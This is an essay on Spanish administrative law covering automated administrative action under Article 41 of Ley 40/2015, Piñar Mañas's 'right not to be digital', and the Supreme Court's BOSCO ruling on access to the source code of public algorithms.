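# José Luis Piñar Mañas on algorithms and automated action in Spanish public administration

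## Who is José Luis Piñar Mañas, and what is automated administrative action in Spanish law?

José Luis Piñar Mañas is a Spanish professor of administrative law, the branch of law that governs how public bodies act and how citizens can challenge them. He trained under Eduardo García de Enterría, a leading figure in modern Spanish administrative law, and later directed the Spanish Data Protection Agency, which enforces privacy law. Piñar Mañas (2018) argued for general principles to govern new technology in *Derecho e innovación tecnológica*, a lecture at CEU San Pablo University in Madrid, where he then held the chair of administrative law. The lecture did not discuss the statute on automated decisions, which other administrative lawyers have examined in detail.

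A royal decree of October 2015 made Piñar president of the public-law section of the General Codification Commission, a body of jurists that has drafted codes and bills for the Ministry of Justice since 1843. The Commission's April 2025 membership list still shows him in that post (Comisión General de Codificación, 2025). The section's interest in drafting rules on AI came up at a meeting in June 2024, according to the Commission's *Memoria de actividades*, but the report records no such assignment by the end of that year. In December 2024 the Commission held a conference on AI in each branch of law. Piñar chaired its panel on fundamental rights and AI, which also dealt with the work of public administrations.

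### What Article 41 requires

Spanish public bodies send out receipts, notices and speeding reports that no official has looked at. Spanish law calls this automated administrative action (*actuación administrativa automatizada*) and regulates it in Article 41 of Ley 40/2015, the statute on the organisation and conduct of public bodies. In 2003, the General Tax Law had already let the tax authorities act automatically, provided they identified which bodies programmed and supervised the system and which would hear appeals. Ley 11/2007, on electronic access to public services, then brought a similar model into general administrative law. Agustí Cerrillo Martínez, a professor at the Open University of Catalonia who also publishes under the Catalan form of his name, notes that the current rules practically reproduce those of 2007 (Cerrillo i Martínez, in *Actividad administrativa automatizada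 y utilización de algoritmos*). The rules that public bodies must now apply to machine learning therefore took shape well before those bodies used it.

Article 41 covers any act or step that a public administration performs wholly by electronic means, within an administrative procedure, and without the direct intervention of a public employee. This includes final decisions, the receipt that an electronic register issues when someone files an application, and automatic checks of the data in the application. A procedure can therefore contain automated steps and still end with a decision that an official makes.

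Ley 40/2015 does not define "electronic means". Ley 11/2007, now repealed, defined the term very broadly as any mechanism, equipment or system for producing, storing or transmitting documents, data and information. That definition does not distinguish between a simple calculation and a trained model.

The reference to a procedure narrows the rule much more. Cerrillo Martínez (2026), in *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente*, a chapter of an administrative law manual, points out that public bodies may also automate transport, traffic management or public safety services, but that these are not automated administrative action in the strict sense. The same limit excludes whatever a public body does with data before it opens a procedure, such as deciding whom to investigate.

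Most of the controversy has been about the requirement that no employee intervene directly. Cerrillo i Martínez explains that people still play a part without direct intervention. Somebody wrote the program, chose its criteria and keeps it running. The definition excludes an employee's involvement in the individual case. If an official opens the file, weighs it and signs, the act is ordinary rather than automated, however much software helped.

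Some scholars once doubted that an administrative act could legally exist without such an official. Ramón Parada, who until his death in 2024 sat on the section of the Codification Commission that Piñar presides over, wrote in 1999 that administrative acts are manifestations of will and that machines have no will. Ten years later, Isaac Martín Delgado concluded that automated action is compatible with the theory by which the law attributes an office-holder's conduct to the public body. Most Spanish scholars now accept this, partly because the statute expressly provides for automated acts.

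Because no official carries out an automated action, the second part of Article 41 requires a public body to name in advance the body or bodies in charge of specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control and, where relevant, of auditing the system and its source code (the instructions programmers write). It must also name the body responsible for the result if a citizen appeals. But the article sets no standard for the specifications and no interval for audits, and the words "where relevant" let a public body argue that it needs no audit. Article 42 allows an electronic seal or a secure verification code in place of an official's signature.

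Royal Decree 203/2021, which implements the statute, adds publication requirements. Under Article 13, a central government body must authorise an automated action by formal resolution and publish the resolution on its official website. Article 11.1.i requires each of these websites to carry an up-to-date list of automated actions. Each entry must describe the system's design and operation, the mechanisms for accountability and transparency, and the data used in its "configuration and learning". A program that applies conditions written in advance does not learn from data, so the drafters evidently expected some automated actions to use machine learning, which the statute does not mention.

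### Which systems fall under the article

Speeding reports are an easy case for Article 41. Fixed-rule programs apply conditions that people have written in advance, and one can compare a measured speed with the limit and draw up the report. Article 41 applies if no employee takes part in that step. Cerrillo Martínez gives the example of a central office for automated traffic reports, set up under a ministerial order of 2007, which has since processed more than twenty million speeding reports without manual handling. BOSCO, the government program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills, is also fixed-rule software.

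Suppose a regional government trains a model on thousands of past applications for care allowances and lets it grant or refuse new ones with nobody reading them. The rules in this machine-learning system come from patterns in the old files, and no official wrote them. Article 41 still applies, because its definition depends on the use of electronic means and the absence of an employee, whatever the technique. The region would have to name the responsible bodies, as it would for a speed camera. It would also have to comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions of this kind.

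Article 41 does not cover systems that only advise an official. For example, a risk-analysis tool might flag a taxpayer, after which an inspector decides whether to open a case. Article 41 does not apply here for two separate reasons. An employee has intervened directly, and no procedure existed when the tool flagged the taxpayer. The article therefore excludes what Cerrillo Martínez describes as the most common use of AI in public administration, which is to support an official who then takes the decision.

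The boundary also depends on what the official actually does. In *El [mal] uso de los algoritmos por la Administración tributaria* (El Derecho, 2026), an article on the Spanish tax agency's use of algorithms, the lawyer Javier Martín Fernández warns of human review in name only, where an official who has too many files, or too much faith in a result that looks objective, simply confirms what the system proposes. Because an employee has formally made the decision, Article 41 does not apply. In practice, the case is hard to distinguish from the model that refuses care allowances by itself, yet the body that runs the advisory tool has no duty under Article 41 to name anyone responsible for the tool's programming or audit.

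### Why scholars find the article too narrow

In *La actuación administrativa algorítmica* (2025), Jesús Tahirí Moreno, a researcher at the University of Zaragoza, proposes a reform centred on this gap. He considers the present concept a relic of an earlier "electronic administration", with meagre guarantees. He would replace it with a wider concept, algorithmic administrative action, covering any tool able to steer what a public body does and to affect a person's legal position, directly or indirectly. It would apply whether or not the tool uses AI and whether or not an official is involved at the end. In support, he cites a December 2023 judgment in which the EU Court of Justice read the GDPR's rule on automated decisions broadly, so that it can cover an automated result that plays a determining part in someone else's decision.

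Tahirí Moreno's proposed test would be harder to apply with certainty than the present one. Under Article 41, a lawyer has to find out whether an employee took part in the case, and can usually get some answer from the file. Under the proposed test, the lawyer would have to establish how far a tool influenced the outcome, which is a matter of degree, and the public body holds nearly all the evidence. Still, the present test is easy to apply partly because a public body can satisfy it with a signature. For that reason it seems to me the weaker of the two, at least for decisions that can lead to someone losing a benefit or being inspected.

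The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, might fill this role instead of Article 41. Cerrillo Martínez expects many public-sector systems to count as high-risk under the Act, which brings extra obligations. These include systems that assess whether a person is eligible for public services. Tahirí Moreno doubts that the Act is enough. He argues that the EU legislature wrote it mainly to keep the single market working and took little account of the peculiarities of public administration. He also reads its definition of AI as restricted to autonomous systems that may adapt after deployment. This second point is weaker because, as he acknowledges, the European Commission treats adaptiveness as optional, although the Court of Justice will have the last word.

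The exclusion of fixed-rule software is harder to answer. In the AI strategy it published in 2024, the Spanish tax agency did not count systems that merely execute rules defined by people as AI, and it said that it selects taxpayers with such systems. Martín Fernández accepts that this is technically correct. But a hand-designed risk model can be as opaque, biased and decisive as a trained one, and taxpayers gain little from knowing which kind was used to select their file.

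Article 41 also does not specify which powers a public body may automate. Some decisions are rule-bound, meaning the official must grant the request if the applicant meets the conditions, while others are discretionary and leave the official a choice. Juli Ponce Solé has called for a "reserve of humanity" that would keep discretionary decisions for people, and Felio Bauzá Martorell, who spoke on Piñar's panel in 2024, would confine automation to simple acts that require no weighing of considerations. Andrés Boix Palop takes nearly the opposite view and expects AI to bring its largest gains in discretionary decisions. Cerrillo i Martínez is between these positions and accepts automation where the system decides at least as well as a person would, which he thinks is more likely in simple settings with plenty of good data than in uncertain ones. His test is sensible as policy, but it gives officials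 no rule to apply.

Boix Palop argues that an algorithm public bodies use to decide cases functions as a regulation, so they should adopt it through the procedure for regulations, publish it and leave it open to the same challenges. Alejandro Huergo Lora replies that algorithms and regulations are different things. If Boix Palop is right, a public body must do much more than name the responsible bodies in advance.

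### Reforms up to December 2026

Several regions have acted ahead of the national parliament. Andalusia banned value judgements by automated action in a 2019 decree, and the Balearic Islands did the same by law in December 2024. Galicia's AI law of April 2025 in principle restricts AI systems that adopt formal administrative acts to cases that require no subjective assessment or legal interpretation. In July 2025, Castilla-La Mancha required human validation for any act outside that category.

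These laws are fairly consistent on discretion, though they apply only in their own regions, and they do less about advisory systems. Tahirí Moreno objects that the Galician law covers only AI, and that the Balearic law adds its extra guarantees to Article 41 only where a public body uses AI, which leaves other algorithms under the weaker general rule. The Castilla-La Mancha solution also has an odd side effect. An official who actually validates an act has intervened in it directly, so Article 41 and its duty to name who programmed and audited the system no longer apply.

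Ley 15/2022 on equal treatment was the first national statute in Spain to mention AI in public administration. It calls for attention to bias, transparency and accountability in the algorithms that public bodies use to make decisions. The definition in Article 41 has not changed, and Cerrillo Martínez's 2026 manual still quotes the 2015 wording as the law in force.

A broader attempt failed this autumn. On 26 May 2026 the government approved a bill on the good use and governance of AI, which would have created an inventory of the AI systems used in the state's administrative procedures (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026). The bill reached parliament in June and was open to amendments until the end of that month (Congreso de los Diputados, *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, 2026). An early general election followed. In *Presupuestos, asilo o Estatuto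 Marco sanitario*, a report for the public broadcaster RTVE on 5 October, Caballero (2026) listed the regulation of AI among the measures that would lapse with the outgoing parliament.

The bill included the inventory, but its first final provision would also have amended the General Tax Law to reinforce the confidentiality of the automated, algorithmic and AI systems that the tax authorities use against fraud. Spain's association of tax advisers proposed an amendment that would at least have given taxpayers intelligible information about a system's logic whenever the system had influenced action against them.

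## What limits does Piñar set on technology in public administration?

Piñar Mañas based his 2018 lecture on the observation that a statute written around one technology is often out of date before anyone has fully applied it. He argued that the newer and more specific the subject, the more lawyers should rely on general principles, because otherwise they end up improvising for a setting that keeps changing.

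The history of Spanish rules on electronic administration supports Piñar Mañas's view. His article *Administración electrónica y protección de datos personales* (2011), based on a talk he gave in May 2008, traced the piecemeal rules that preceded Ley 11/2007. The government issued a decree on electronic techniques in 1996, added a chapter on notifications in 2003 and repealed the decree in 2009. Between the talk and its publication, at least four more measures appeared that he could not take into account. He said this did not affect his text, which was more general.

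Piñar took the idea from his teacher, García de Enterría, and read the audience a long passage that García de Enterría had written in 1961. The German jurist von Kirchmann had jibed that three correcting words from the legislator turn whole libraries into rubbish. García de Enterría replied that the great legal works had survived because they set out the principles on which a legal order rests. He credited the superiority of Roman law to its jurists, who reasoned from principles, and thought other peoples might well have had better statutes. He also rejected the view that lawyers need only collect the principles a legislature has put into its statutes, because that does not answer von Kirchmann.

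### Law, technology and ethics

Piñar also considers whether law can still set terms for technology at all. He approaches the question through a debate, published in 2001, between the jurist Natalino Irti and the philosopher Emanuele Severino. Irti held that law always orders the matter it regulates. Severino thought that technology would become the rule and that everything else would be subject to it.

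Piñar wants law to keep its ordering role, but he concedes a good deal to Severino's side, accepting that laws work only in step with social and technological reality and should not hold back technical progress. He still expects them to shut out the unscrupulous. He thinks law cannot manage this alone, so he adds ethics to the conversation between law and technology and calls the result a "trilogue". His examples are research ethics committees and the ethics advisory group of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog. He does not explain who decides when an ethics committee disagrees with a statute.

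Piñar argues that legislation should fix the essential principles of a field and the formal rules that make them effective, such as rules of procedure. Codes of conduct, a form of self-regulation, can then adapt those principles to particular cases, with the participation of people who work in the field and without the delays of lawmaking. But a code must bind those who write or join it, or it is only a unilateral declaration with no legal effect on anyone else. He also rules out using self-regulation to define fundamental rights. He gives no example from a public body, but one can infer that an agency could write its own code on how to test a benefits program but could not decide how much privacy applicants keep.

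### The right not to be digital

Piñar argues that the law should recognise the rights of the person first and those of the digital person afterwards, because "person" is the noun and "digital" only the adjective. Among these rights he includes a right not to be digital (*derecho a no ser digital*), which lets people deal with public authorities without having to use digital means.

His main example is a comparison of two statutes. Ley 11/2007 gave citizens a right to deal with public bodies electronically. Article 14 of Ley 39/2015, the current statute on administrative procedure, requires some groups to do so for every step of a procedure. These are legal persons such as companies and associations, entities without legal personality, members of professions with compulsory registration, public employees, and anyone who represents a party that has this duty.

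Piñar argues that Article 12, which requires public bodies to guarantee that people can deal with them electronically, cannot justify making the electronic channel the only one. He says that having a right to all the tools one needs to be digital is very different from having an obligation to be digital. He also supports a right of access to the internet, since education, free expression and even access to justice increasingly depend on it.

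Elsewhere in the lecture, Piñar goes further, citing *Smart cities* (Piñar Mañas, Suárez Ojeda and colleagues, 2017), a volume he had directed the year before. He argues that people should benefit from innovation in their dealings with public authorities even if they choose not to take part in it, and that nobody should have to become a database to live in a city. On this view, a resident who carries no phone should still get the better bus service that other people's location data made possible.

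The contrast between the two statutes is less sharp than Piñar suggests. Sánchez Lamelas (2023), in *La reciente jurisprudencia sobre la obligación de utilizar medios electrónicos*, notes that Article 27.6 of Ley 11/2007 already contained the rule now found in Article 14.3. That rule allows public bodies to impose the duty to use electronic means, by regulation, on groups of individuals who demonstrably have the necessary means. Article 14.1 still generally lets individuals choose their channel. In 2015 parliament added a list of groups on whom the statute itself imposes the duty.

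Piñar's argument fits that list rather poorly, because a company is not a human being whose personhood comes before anything digital, and a notary files documents as part of the job. The argument is more persuasive for a small association run by retired volunteers, which is also a legal person. It is strongest for the individuals covered by Article 14.3, whom Piñar does not discuss in the lecture.

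Piñar proposes a principle of "inclusion by design and by default" for people with disabilities. Whenever an innovation could affect their quality of life, its designers would have to ensure from the outset that it excludes none of them and choose the most inclusive solution possible. He would also require a kind of inclusion impact assessment. Both ideas resemble duties in the GDPR, which requires data protection by design and, for high-risk uses of data, an impact assessment.

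Programmers could apply this principle. For example, a team building an online form for disability benefits would have to test it with blind users before launch. But one layout may suit blind applicants and another people with intellectual disabilities, and "most inclusive" does not settle which to use. The principle also leaves out an older person who has no disability but cannot use the form, and who would have to rely on the right not to be digital.

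### From the 2008 talk to the 2018 lecture

Piñar was much more favourable to electronic administration in the 2011 article. He expected Ley 11/2007 to become one of the most important statutes in Spanish administrative law and concluded that it was on the right track. He accepted that technology makes public bodies more efficient and improves their services, but warned that it could widen the digital divide. He cited Article 4 of the statute, which prohibited restricting or discriminating against citizens who used non-electronic means.

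His concern for people outside the digital world therefore predates the lecture by a decade. It became a criticism once parliament had turned a right into a duty for some groups. His views changed less than the law did, but his emphasis shifted. In 2011 he treated data protection as the chief safeguard, and by 2018 he had added the freedom to stay out of the digital world altogether.

In the earlier article, Piñar Mañas also wrote that the computer program, rather than the administration, may end up conditioning the decision. He gave the example of electronic auctions for public contracts, where the contract goes to the most economically advantageous offer, which need not be the cheapest. The assessment therefore involves some subjective judgement, and much depends on the formula in the program. The same concern applies to the advisory systems that Article 41 does not cover, but he drew no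 specific rule from it.

His treatment of digital identity changed more. In 2011 he discussed it mainly as a credential, the electronic identity card, which identifies its holder and lets them sign documents. He judged the data on the card adequate and not excessive for both purposes. In the lecture, he describes identity as something others can build from a person's online behaviour. Algorithms that keep offering people what they already like may narrow their personality and make them easier to control. His example is advertising, and he does not extend the point to public bodies.

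He and Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo later directed *Sociedad digital y Derecho*, a collection of about fifty articles that the Ministry of Economy and Enterprise (2019) presented in March 2019. At the launch, the minister, Nadia Calviño, said that digital transformation was unstoppable and that the only choice left was how to take part in it. That may be true of a country, but if it were applied to each citizen, it would leave no room for the right that Piñar had defended a year earlier.

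### Compulsory electronic dealings in the courts

Since the lecture, Spanish courts have ruled several times on requiring people to deal with public bodies electronically. In May 2021 the Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) decided a challenge to a pandemic-era ministerial order that required candidates for specialist health training to apply online. As Sánchez Lamelas explains, the court found that Article 14.3 requires a regulation, and that the order was only an administrative act for one round of applications. The court added that only the government, by royal decree, could take away an individual's right to choose whether to deal with public bodies electronically. A year later, in ruling 610/2022, it accepted a ministerial order in cases where the law did not call for a royal decree.

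Lawmakers have bypassed Article 14.3. A decree-law of September 2020 allowed ministers to require electronic dealings when announcing annual selection processes, and a 2021 decree made them the general rule in central government recruitment. Galicia has required university students and the self-employed to deal with its administration electronically since 2019. Sánchez Lamelas objects that the Galician legislature simply assumed they all had the means and skills to do so.

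People required to deal with the administration electronically also lose some ordinary protections. Article 12.2 gives a right to help with electronic procedures only to people who are free not to use them. An online form may also reject an incomplete application that someone could hand in at a counter and correct later. Cotino Hueso (2018), in *La obligación de relacionarse electrónicamente con la Administración y sus escasas garantías*, had already pointed out the missing right to assistance. González Ríos (2023) criticises the decline of in-person dealings and argues that public bodies have gained power at the expense of citizens' guarantees.

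The largest dispute has been about income tax. Spain's association of tax advisers, AEDAF, challenged a 2019 order that made everyone file online, and lost in the first court. The Supreme Court reversed that decision and annulled the requirement in *Sentencia 953/2023, de 11 de julio de 2023* (2023). According to Crónica Económica, the court reasoned that Article 14 gives citizens a right to deal electronically with the administration but does not oblige them to. AEDAF had meanwhile challenged the equivalent order for 2023. The state's lawyers conceded that case because of the Supreme Court's ruling, according to the judgment of the Audiencia Nacional, the national court that heard it.

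The victory did not last long. After an amendment to the income tax law, the finance ministry kept electronic filing compulsory for 2023 income, and taxpayers could file through the website, by telephone or at an office, as El Cronista reported in *Cambia la declaración de Renta*. The authorities may require electronic filing as long as they guarantee personal assistance, according to *Choque entre la Justicia y Hacienda por la presentación telemática del IRPF*, a press report that AEDAF republished. This is a reasonable compromise and probably gives most people what Piñar was asking for. Taxpayers cannot post a paper form, but they can sit down with an official who enters the figures, and so benefit from the technology without having to use it.

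It also weakens the efficiency argument, the main defence of compulsory electronic dealings. Much of the gain comes from what public bodies do among themselves. Piñar's 2011 article mentions two decrees of 2006 that ended the requirement to bring photocopies of identity cards and residence certificates to central government offices. With the applicant's consent, officials could check identity data electronically, and the applicant could still come in person. Efficiency is therefore a better reason for public bodies to work electronically than for requiring citizens to do so.

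A town hall has limited money to staff counters and telephone lines. In a study of the city council of Jaén, Palomares Herrera weighs efficiency and better services against keeping some in-person dealings. But closing counters shifts part of the cost to the public. According to Sánchez Lamelas, Spain's ombudsman has complained that people have to pay advisers to complete procedures that are supposed to be free.

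### Can general principles decide a case?

The tax litigation fits poorly with Piñar's faith in principles. AEDAF won on the wording of Article 14, but the ministry got its way again once the tax statute was worded differently. The equality rule in Article 4 of Ley 11/2007, which Piñar had praised, was also lost when parliament repealed that statute. This would not have surprised García de Enterría, since the legislature can undo a principle that exists only in a statute as easily as any other rule, with what von Kirchmann called three words.

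Principles have more force when they rest on the constitution, as an example in Piñar's 2011 article shows. The 1999 data protection law allowed public bodies to pass personal data to one another for unrelated purposes if a regulation provided for it. In ruling 292/2000, the Constitutional Court struck down this provision. It held that people have a fundamental right to control their own data and that only a statute may set the limits of that right, so the administration could not authorise these transfers through its own regulations. The court's reasoning did not depend on a rule about any particular database or network, and it would apply equally well to systems built later.

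The right not to be digital would need similar support to bind parliament. That support might come from Cotino Hueso's argument that a statute requiring people to deal with the administration electronically could be unconstitutional if it leads in particular cases to discrimination or leaves people unable to defend themselves. This would help people who lack the equipment or skills, but it would do little for competent people who own a computer and prefer not to use it, whom Piñar's right is also meant to protect.

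## What reasons is a citizen owed, and who may see the source code?

In his 2018 lecture, Piñar Mañas accepted that general principles leave more to the judgement of whoever applies them. His example was Article 24 of the GDPR, which requires organisations that handle personal data to take "appropriate" measures, in view of the risks, and to be able to show that they comply. The article does not say which measures are appropriate. Piñar observed that such a rule greatly widens the discretion of the supervisory authority, and even of the courts, and that they therefore have a greater duty to give reasons, especially when they impose penalties.

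He was thinking of regulators and judges. A company fined under such an open-ended rule cannot work out from the text what it should have done, so it depends on the reasons given for the fine. One can infer that a public body owes at least as full an explanation when a program applies an open-ended standard. The argument applies less to a program that checks fixed conditions, because hardly any discretion remains. In that case, the duty to give reasons has to come from the statute.

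Piñar has also worked on transparency. In 2009 he published a study of security, transparency and data protection, whose title calls the balance between them "necessary and uncertain", and in 2014 he edited a volume on transparency and access to information. He sat on the working group for Spain's third open government plan. The lecture lists both books but draws on the first only for a remark about the speed of technological change. It does not mention source code or BOSCO, which the government had put into service less than three months before he spoke.

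### Which decisions need reasons

Article 35 of Ley 39/2015 requires public bodies to state briefly the facts and legal grounds of certain acts. These include acts that limit a person's rights or legitimate interests, decisions on appeals, departures from a body's earlier practice, refusals to admit evidence, penalties, and any use of a discretionary power. An authority that gives an applicant everything they asked for usually does not have to give reasons.

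The list in Article 35 depends on how an act affects people. Neither that list nor Article 41 of Ley 40/2015 makes an exception for acts that a program produces. The Tribunal Supremo said expressly in *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025), which ended the BOSCO litigation, that Article 35 also applies to automated administrative action.

The duty to give reasons should be easy to meet with fixed-rule software. A program that compares an income with a limit, for example, can be designed to print both figures. When a system only advises, the official who signs the decision must give the reasons. "The system flagged this file" would not be enough, because it includes neither a fact about the person nor a legal ground.

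Reasons and source code serve different purposes. If BOSCO turned down a mother of two, proper reasons would include the income the program found, the number of people it counted in her household and the limit it applied, and she might notice that it had missed one of her children. The source code wouldn't help her find that mistake because it contains none of her data. It would show how the program treats everybody, including whether it handles widows' pensions correctly, which can't be learned from a single refusal letter.

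The Supreme Court reasoned that the grounds of an automated decision lie in the parameters written into the code, so access to the code lets people check those grounds against the law. This is true of the general rule the program follows, but the code does not record what the program found out about a particular household, and few people who apply for help with their electricity bill can read code.

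### What BOSCO checks

The discount, known as the *bono social*, reduces the energy charge by 35% for vulnerable consumers and by 50% for severely vulnerable ones, according to the judgment. Most applicants qualify if their income is below a limit that depends on household size. The limit can rise if, for example, someone in the home has a disability, is a single parent or has suffered gender violence. Large families, pensioners on the minimum pension and recipients of the minimum living income can qualify whatever they earn.

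People apply to an electricity company, which enters their details in BOSCO on the ministry's website. The program checks the details against official databases and shows whether the applicant meets the requirements. If it cannot complete the check, it shows that instead. The company has to follow the result and passes it on to the customer.

BOSCO gives no reasons for a refusal. It gives a reason only when it has been unable to decide, in which case the company rejects the application and tells the customer why. The Tribunal Supremo thought it reasonable to keep the details from the company, which has no need to know, for example, that a customer has suffered gender violence. But the ministry gave applicants no other way to find out the reasons. They could complain to the consumer services, but they would not know what they had to disprove.

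Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors public institutions, said the program wrongly refused the discount to widows and asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require. It wanted the code so it could check for other errors. The Supreme Court did not decide whether these errors existed, but it noted that a fault in an automatic system multiplies. A program that misapplies the rule on widows repeats the mistake throughout the country, not just in the files one clerk handles.

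### Seven years of refusals

On 17 September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for the program's technical specification, its test results, its source code and any other document that explained how it worked. The ministry did not reply, which counted as a refusal. Civio complained to the Council for Transparency and Good Governance, which reviews refusals under Ley 19/2013, the transparency law.

The ministry now argued that a computer program was neither "contents" nor "documents" and so fell outside the law. It added that disclosure would endanger national and public security and let others copy the program. In February 2019 the Council rejected the security argument, for which the ministry had offered almost no reasoning, but accepted that intellectual property protected the code. It ordered the ministry to hand over everything else.

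Civio received one document describing what the program did and how, and another listing typical applicants and the result the program should give for each. In December 2021 a central administrative court in Madrid held that these were enough to judge whether BOSCO worked properly. It reasoned that an administrative body took the decision and merely used the program at one stage, and that anyone who disagreed could challenge the decision under the rules on the discount, without looking at the software.

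The court also accepted the security argument that the Council had rejected. The official whose unit ran BOSCO warned that attackers could study the code for undiscovered flaws, then read sensitive data in connected databases or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that disclosing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more serious. The Audiencia Nacional upheld the ruling in April 2024 and ordered Civio to pay the costs of the appeal.

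Civio (2025) called these security arguments bizarre. The cryptocurrency example is rather far-fetched, but the concern about databases that record who has suffered gender violence is serious and deserved an answer.

Meanwhile, the Council had reversed its position on access to algorithms in decisions of January and September 2024, and it withdrew from the Supreme Court case instead of defending its 2019 ruling. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025), published when the foundation filed its appeal, presented the dispute as concerning all programs that decide on people's rights.

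### How the Supreme Court weighed the limits

Under Ley 19/2013, anyone may request public information without giving a reason. Article 14 lists twelve interests that can limit access, including public security and intellectual property. A public body that relies on one of them must show that the limit is justified and proportionate in that case, and must consider whether a greater interest favours disclosure. The Supreme Court described access to public information as a constitutional right, although this right does not have the stronger protection of a fundamental right.

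The court agreed with the government that copyright covered BOSCO's code. It reasoned that copyright gives authors a temporary monopoly so that they can recover their investment and have a reason to create more. That justification is much weaker for BOSCO, because the state wrote it to comply with the electricity rules and does not compete in a market with it. The mere risk that someone would use the code without permission was not enough to refuse a request made to check who gets help with their bills.

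The court accepted the lower courts' finding that disclosure carried some risk to security, because it could not reopen questions of fact. But it objected that they had never weighed that risk against the interest in access. The Cryptologic Centre's argument was also too broad. If disclosure makes every application more vulnerable, and that is enough to refuse, nobody could ever obtain the source code of a public program.

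There were also arguments for disclosure. A ministry that expects outsiders to read its code has a reason to write it more carefully, and independent readers may find flaws early. The government had itself published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing application. The code Civio had asked for contained no applicants' data. The court added that because no independent authority supervised such programs, effective control depended on access to the algorithm or the code, apart from going to court.

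This reasoning is persuasive for BOSCO, but it would not justify disclosing the source code of every system. The government had also argued that inspection and control needed protection, and the court rejected this because nobody had explained how it applied. A tax agency could explain this much better, since taxpayers who know exactly what triggers an inspection can arrange their affairs to avoid one.

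The Bosco ruling establishes the principle of algorithmic transparency, but the court said only that transparency may sometimes require access to source code, which must still be weighed case by case. Civio described the ruling more broadly, writing that it now applied to "any, any algorithm" used by public administrations that affects citizens. Wisner Glusko (2025), in *El impacto del Caso Bosco*, likewise treats it as consolidating algorithmic transparency. Civio's role as a watchdog and the social purpose of the discount both counted in its favour. Someone who is only curious about a parking-permit program has the same right to ask, but a weaker case if the authority can point to a real risk.

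### What the court ordered, and whether the ministry has complied

The court annulled the Council's 2019 decision and ordered the administration to give Civio the source code, so Civio can look for errors in the program. The court did not order the ministry to publish the code for everyone, or to give rejected applicants the reasons for BOSCO's results in their own cases.

It is also unclear what Civio may do with the code. In discussing copyright, the court suggested the administration could reduce the risk by prohibiting redistribution or imposing a duty of confidentiality, but the order contains no such condition. A strict confidentiality duty would fit badly with the court's emphasis on public scrutiny, because citizens would have to take Civio's word for what it had found.

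The ministry had still not delivered the code at the end of 2025, and Civio's management report for that year listed enforcing the judgment as a goal for 2026. As of late August 2026, there was no announcement of delivery on the foundation's English-language news page, but this is weak evidence because the page's newest item was from November 2025. It remains unconfirmed whether the ministry has complied as of December 2026.

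Such delay is common. Civio counted 324 transparency rulings that central government bodies had failed to obey between 2015 and March 2025, and another 942 at regional and local level.

### Are public algorithms regulations?

Civio also argued that BOSCO translates the rules on the discount into a formula and so becomes the real regulation for each applicant. Spanish copyright law does not protect regulations or administrative acts, so accepting this argument would have removed the copyright objection. The Tribunal Supremo rejected it, holding that BOSCO is a tool for checking conditions that a statute and a royal decree have already laid down. Civio conceded at the hearing that copyright applied.

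Civio's argument is an instance of Boix Palop's view that public bodies should adopt and publish such algorithms as regulations. People could then read the code before anyone was refused, without waiting seven years for a foundation to litigate. A successful challenge to the program could also correct an error for everyone at once.

The widows' situation in the BOSCO case supports Huergo Lora's objection to this view. If the royal decree entitles them to the discount and the program denies it, the program is wrong. As the state's lawyers told the Supreme Court, an applicant has to prove that she meets the legal conditions, not that the software failed. Treating the code as a regulation might even give the error some authority, because officials generally apply a regulation until someone annuls it. Each correction would also have to go through a slow procedure designed for legal texts.

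The objection is convincing as a point about BOSCO's legal classification. It is less convincing in practice, because a widow who does not know why the program refused her can hardly tell which condition to prove. It is weaker still where the software contains the only general rule. For example, a risk model might give late filing twice the weight of a missing invoice, although no statute or decree mentions either weight. Boix Palop's demand for publication seems right in such cases, whether or not one calls the model a regulation. Parliament could require public bodies to publish such criteria without putting every software update through the full procedure for regulations.

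### What source code leaves out in machine learning

Access to BOSCO's code is useful because a programmer and a lawyer can compare it with the royal decree line by line. The Supreme Court described algorithms as chains of pre-established instructions, which fits this kind of program. In a machine-learning system, the instructions people write are mostly for training and running the model. The criteria that distinguish applicants are in numerical values that training produces from data. Two regions could use identical source code, train the model on different files and refuse different people.

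The source code of the care allowance model might show that it reads an applicant's age, income and postcode. To learn how much the postcode matters, an auditor would also need the trained values, and even these would be hard to read directly. The auditor could run the model repeatedly, changing one detail at a time, to see when the answer changes. This can uncover bias, but there is no written rule to compare the results with.

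Training data and tests can reveal faults that the source code does not show. Civio reported on a system for distinguishing moles from skin cancer. Its developers had trained it almost entirely on white people, and it missed one in three melanomas and mistook one in five benign moles for cancer.

Under Ley 15/2022, public bodies should encourage mechanisms against bias that cover training data as well as design, where technically feasible. Giving access to the data would raise a privacy problem that BOSCO's code did not, because past applications for care allowances contain a lot of information about people's health. The transparency law protects this information strictly unless the authority removes whatever identifies them. Test results are easier to release, and the Council ordered the ministry to hand over BOSCO's in 2019.

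Article 35 also applies to these systems. A letter that gave only the applicant's model score, such as 0.31, would contain no fact about her circumstances and no legal ground for refusing her. If a region cannot say which condition she failed to meet, it should not use the model alone to refuse her, even if it has published the code, the trained values and the test results.

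## Who is responsible for an automated decision, and how can a citizen contest it?

At the end of his 2018 lecture, Piñar Mañas listed artificial intelligence among the subjects that would take a lifetime to cover. He asked, but did not answer, how the law would define the framework for taking decisions in legal relations and what liability regime would be needed. No later answer from him has been found.

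The European Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. Anyone in Spain harmed by a public body's automated decision therefore depends mainly on the general rules about appeals and compensation.

### Complying, and being able to prove it

In the lecture, Piñar comes closest to answering this question when he discusses accountability, the duty under Article 24 of the GDPR to comply with the regulation and be able to show it. He traces this approach to English-speaking countries, from which continental Europe has taken the ideas of accountability, risk assessment and compliance. In his view, the approach requires a responsible commitment from those who must follow a rule, whether the rule comes from a legislature or a code of conduct.

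He did not apply this to an algorithm in a public body, but one can infer roughly what it would involve. For each refusal, a housing department would need to record which version of the program ran, what data it retrieved and from which register, and which condition the applicant failed. It would also need to keep the results of tests before launch and a log of complaints and corrections. Article 24 requires organisations to review their measures where necessary, so a test from the year of launch would prove little once the income limits had changed.

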